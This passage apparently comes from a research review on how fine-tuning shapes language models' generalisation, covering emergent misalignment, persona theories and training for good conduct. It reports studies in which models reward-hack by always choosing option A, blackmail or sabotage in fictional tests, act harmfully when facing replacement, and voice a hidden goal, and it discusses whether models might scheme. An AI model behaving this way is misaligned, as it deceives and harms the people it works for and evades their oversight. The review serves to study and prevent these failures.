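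The two explanations can also work together. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on behaviours such as mentioning goblins or praising the user before solving a problem. Each model was trained under a fixed instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a description of an unusual character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each instruction moved the model's activity from its default state. The larger the shift, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that instruction (the correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another). They also trained a model to respond under a "playful" instruction as it did by default, and then taught it flattery under that instruction. The flattery spread much further than it did without the first step, and the gap between the training instruction and others shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 points.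 As with early goals in maze agents, earlier training affected what the model learned later.

Contrasting examples can sharpen a condition that a model has learned. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael, which another model had written under an instruction to answer in German. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael.

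### How robust the effect is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated between training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and on safe financial advice. Risky advice produced emergent misalignment, as expected. About 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse it, and the model appeared to resist a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The misalignment was reproducible, but its apparently easy reversal depended heavily on a superficial feature of the data.

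*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. The security-course control does not always reduce misalignment either. In Nadaf's experiments with a smaller model than GPT-4o, code with the educational framing led to misaligned answers in 4.5–8.0% of cases, compared with 1.8–5.2% for the ordinary insecure code. The persona explanation predicts the opposite order. Measurements of the first training step showed a small difference in the predicted direction, but the model's answers did not.

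A single misalignment rate can also hide what a model has learned. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues introduced a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on good answers to the same questions. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so it is unlikely that fine-tuning alone or leading test questions caused the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate could have very different profiles. Knowing that two models had generalised their bad training equally widely would therefore not be enough to tell that one had become, say, deceptive and the other abusive. The team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so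 some of the differences may be due to chance.

### When the right answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used only correct examples, unlike the bad examples that cause emergent misalignment. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions, always with the right answer in position A, and trained language models on them by reinforcement learning. A model could therefore earn the same reward by solving each problem or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers in random positions.

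Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right. After the same training with shuffled answers, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1 8B did not, so size alone does not explain the difference.

Some models worked out the right answer but chose a different one. In a problem about juice box prices, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters correctly calculated a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but chose A. A language model used to judge the Qwen model's reasoning found this kind of mismatch in about 66% of test problems. A stricter check, which used only the final number in the reasoning, found it in 19%.

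This closely resembles the coin experiment, as Mishra and colleagues point out. In both cases the reward was correct throughout training, a second rule earned the same reward, and changing the position of the coin or the answer revealed which rule the system had learned. Neither failure looks like memorisation. Choosing A requires no knowledge of particular problems and can be applied to any multiple-choice test. One small model chose A for 72–80% of questions on subjects such as biology and logic, compared with 24–32% after training with shuffled answers. Some models could still find the correct answer but did not choose it, so having the right concept did not prevent the failure.

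The resemblance does not extend to goals. The coin agent used its skill to get past enemies and obstacles on the way to the end of the level, whereas a model that always chooses A no longer uses its mathematical skill to make the choice. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, treating the model as a device with a fixed rule predicts its behaviour at least as well as treating it as an agent with a goal. The training may have encouraged such a rule, because the models first learned to give a letter alone, then a letter followed by reasoning, and only at the end reasoning followed by a letter.

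Another test supports this reading. The researchers asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 trials when killing was option A, and never when killing was option B. Someone who saw only the first ordering might have concluded that the model had acquired a murderous goal. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers reduced the rate only to 70%, so the rule of choosing option A was persistent even though it had nothing to do with killing.

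### Reasons and examples of good conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested whether good conduct can spread from narrow training as widely as bad conduct can. The researchers used fictional situations that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

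Training on data less similar to the tests was even more efficient. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the tempting situations, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that was trained on tempting situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on tempting situations.

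The persona account offers a plausible explanation. Many characters would not blackmail someone, including one that failed to notice the opportunity, but far fewer would carefully explain their refusal. However, the experiments did not isolate the effect of reasons. The best advice came from having Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misconduct rose to 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

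Kutasov and colleagues also worried that a model trained on documents about the constitution might memorise the text without acting on it. They found that models which recalled more facts from the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. More training on the documents could have caused all three improvements, but memorisation was not a sign of bad generalisation. The model needed to store some facts about its intended character before it could act on them.

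Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide the clearest evidence that earlier training can determine what a model learns from later examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents. One set explained cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and the other by a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on politics and culture. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

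An investigator who knew about the documents could have predicted which value each copy would adopt. Classifying the copies as generalisers would not have helped, because both generalised. The experiment also shows how developers might use a model's existing concepts to favour the intended goal, although a stated preference for cheap clothes is very different from a goal that guides months of work.

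The same method helped in a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent found out that another system might replace it. Training on documents about the intended principles, and then on examples of good conduct, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on good examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of these examples, however, the second model did about as well without the documents as with them.

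It is less clear that principles work better than detailed rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues started from five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or many specific rules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both additions improved the models' conduct. Explanations did more to prevent models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. One model did this 20% of the time with the five rules alone, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations.

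### Personas and fixed goals

On one reading of these results, a language model has no goal of its own but can play many characters, and each situation brings out one of them. This is close to Belrose and Pope's view that a model's apparent goals depend on context, but a persona is more unified than a bag of heuristics. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Under this definition, a person may be formal at work and casual with friends but must have the same values in both settings. The paper also raises the concern that the Assistant may be a patchwork of many speakers, with values that nobody intended.

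Some behaviour fits this reading well. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if part of its training applied only to a character called Claude. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, and think the model chose it because it suited a familiar type of fictional AI. A model's stated goal may therefore be evidence only of the character the prompt suggested.

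Other results suggest that changing a model's default character can also affect its behaviour in other characters, even when it is instructed to do the opposite. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests without any special instruction. When they then explicitly told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, compared with none before the training.

The persona account also gives researchers a lot of freedom in choosing a character. Insecure code could come from a malicious, careless or sarcastic programmer, and researchers often decide which one the model has adopted only after seeing its answers. To predict a goal, they would have to measure how strongly the model associates each character with the training data. Zhao and colleagues began to do this by measuring distances between personas.

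Marks and colleagues do not know whether the Assistant persona accounts for everything an AI system does. The underlying model might be like a simulator with no aims of its own, or like an actor who plays the Assistant for private reasons, which would include scheming. They expect that the answer could change as training changes. One way to test this would be to give an agent a long task under one persona, switch it to another with different values, and check whether its actions still favoured an outcome that neither persona had reason to want.
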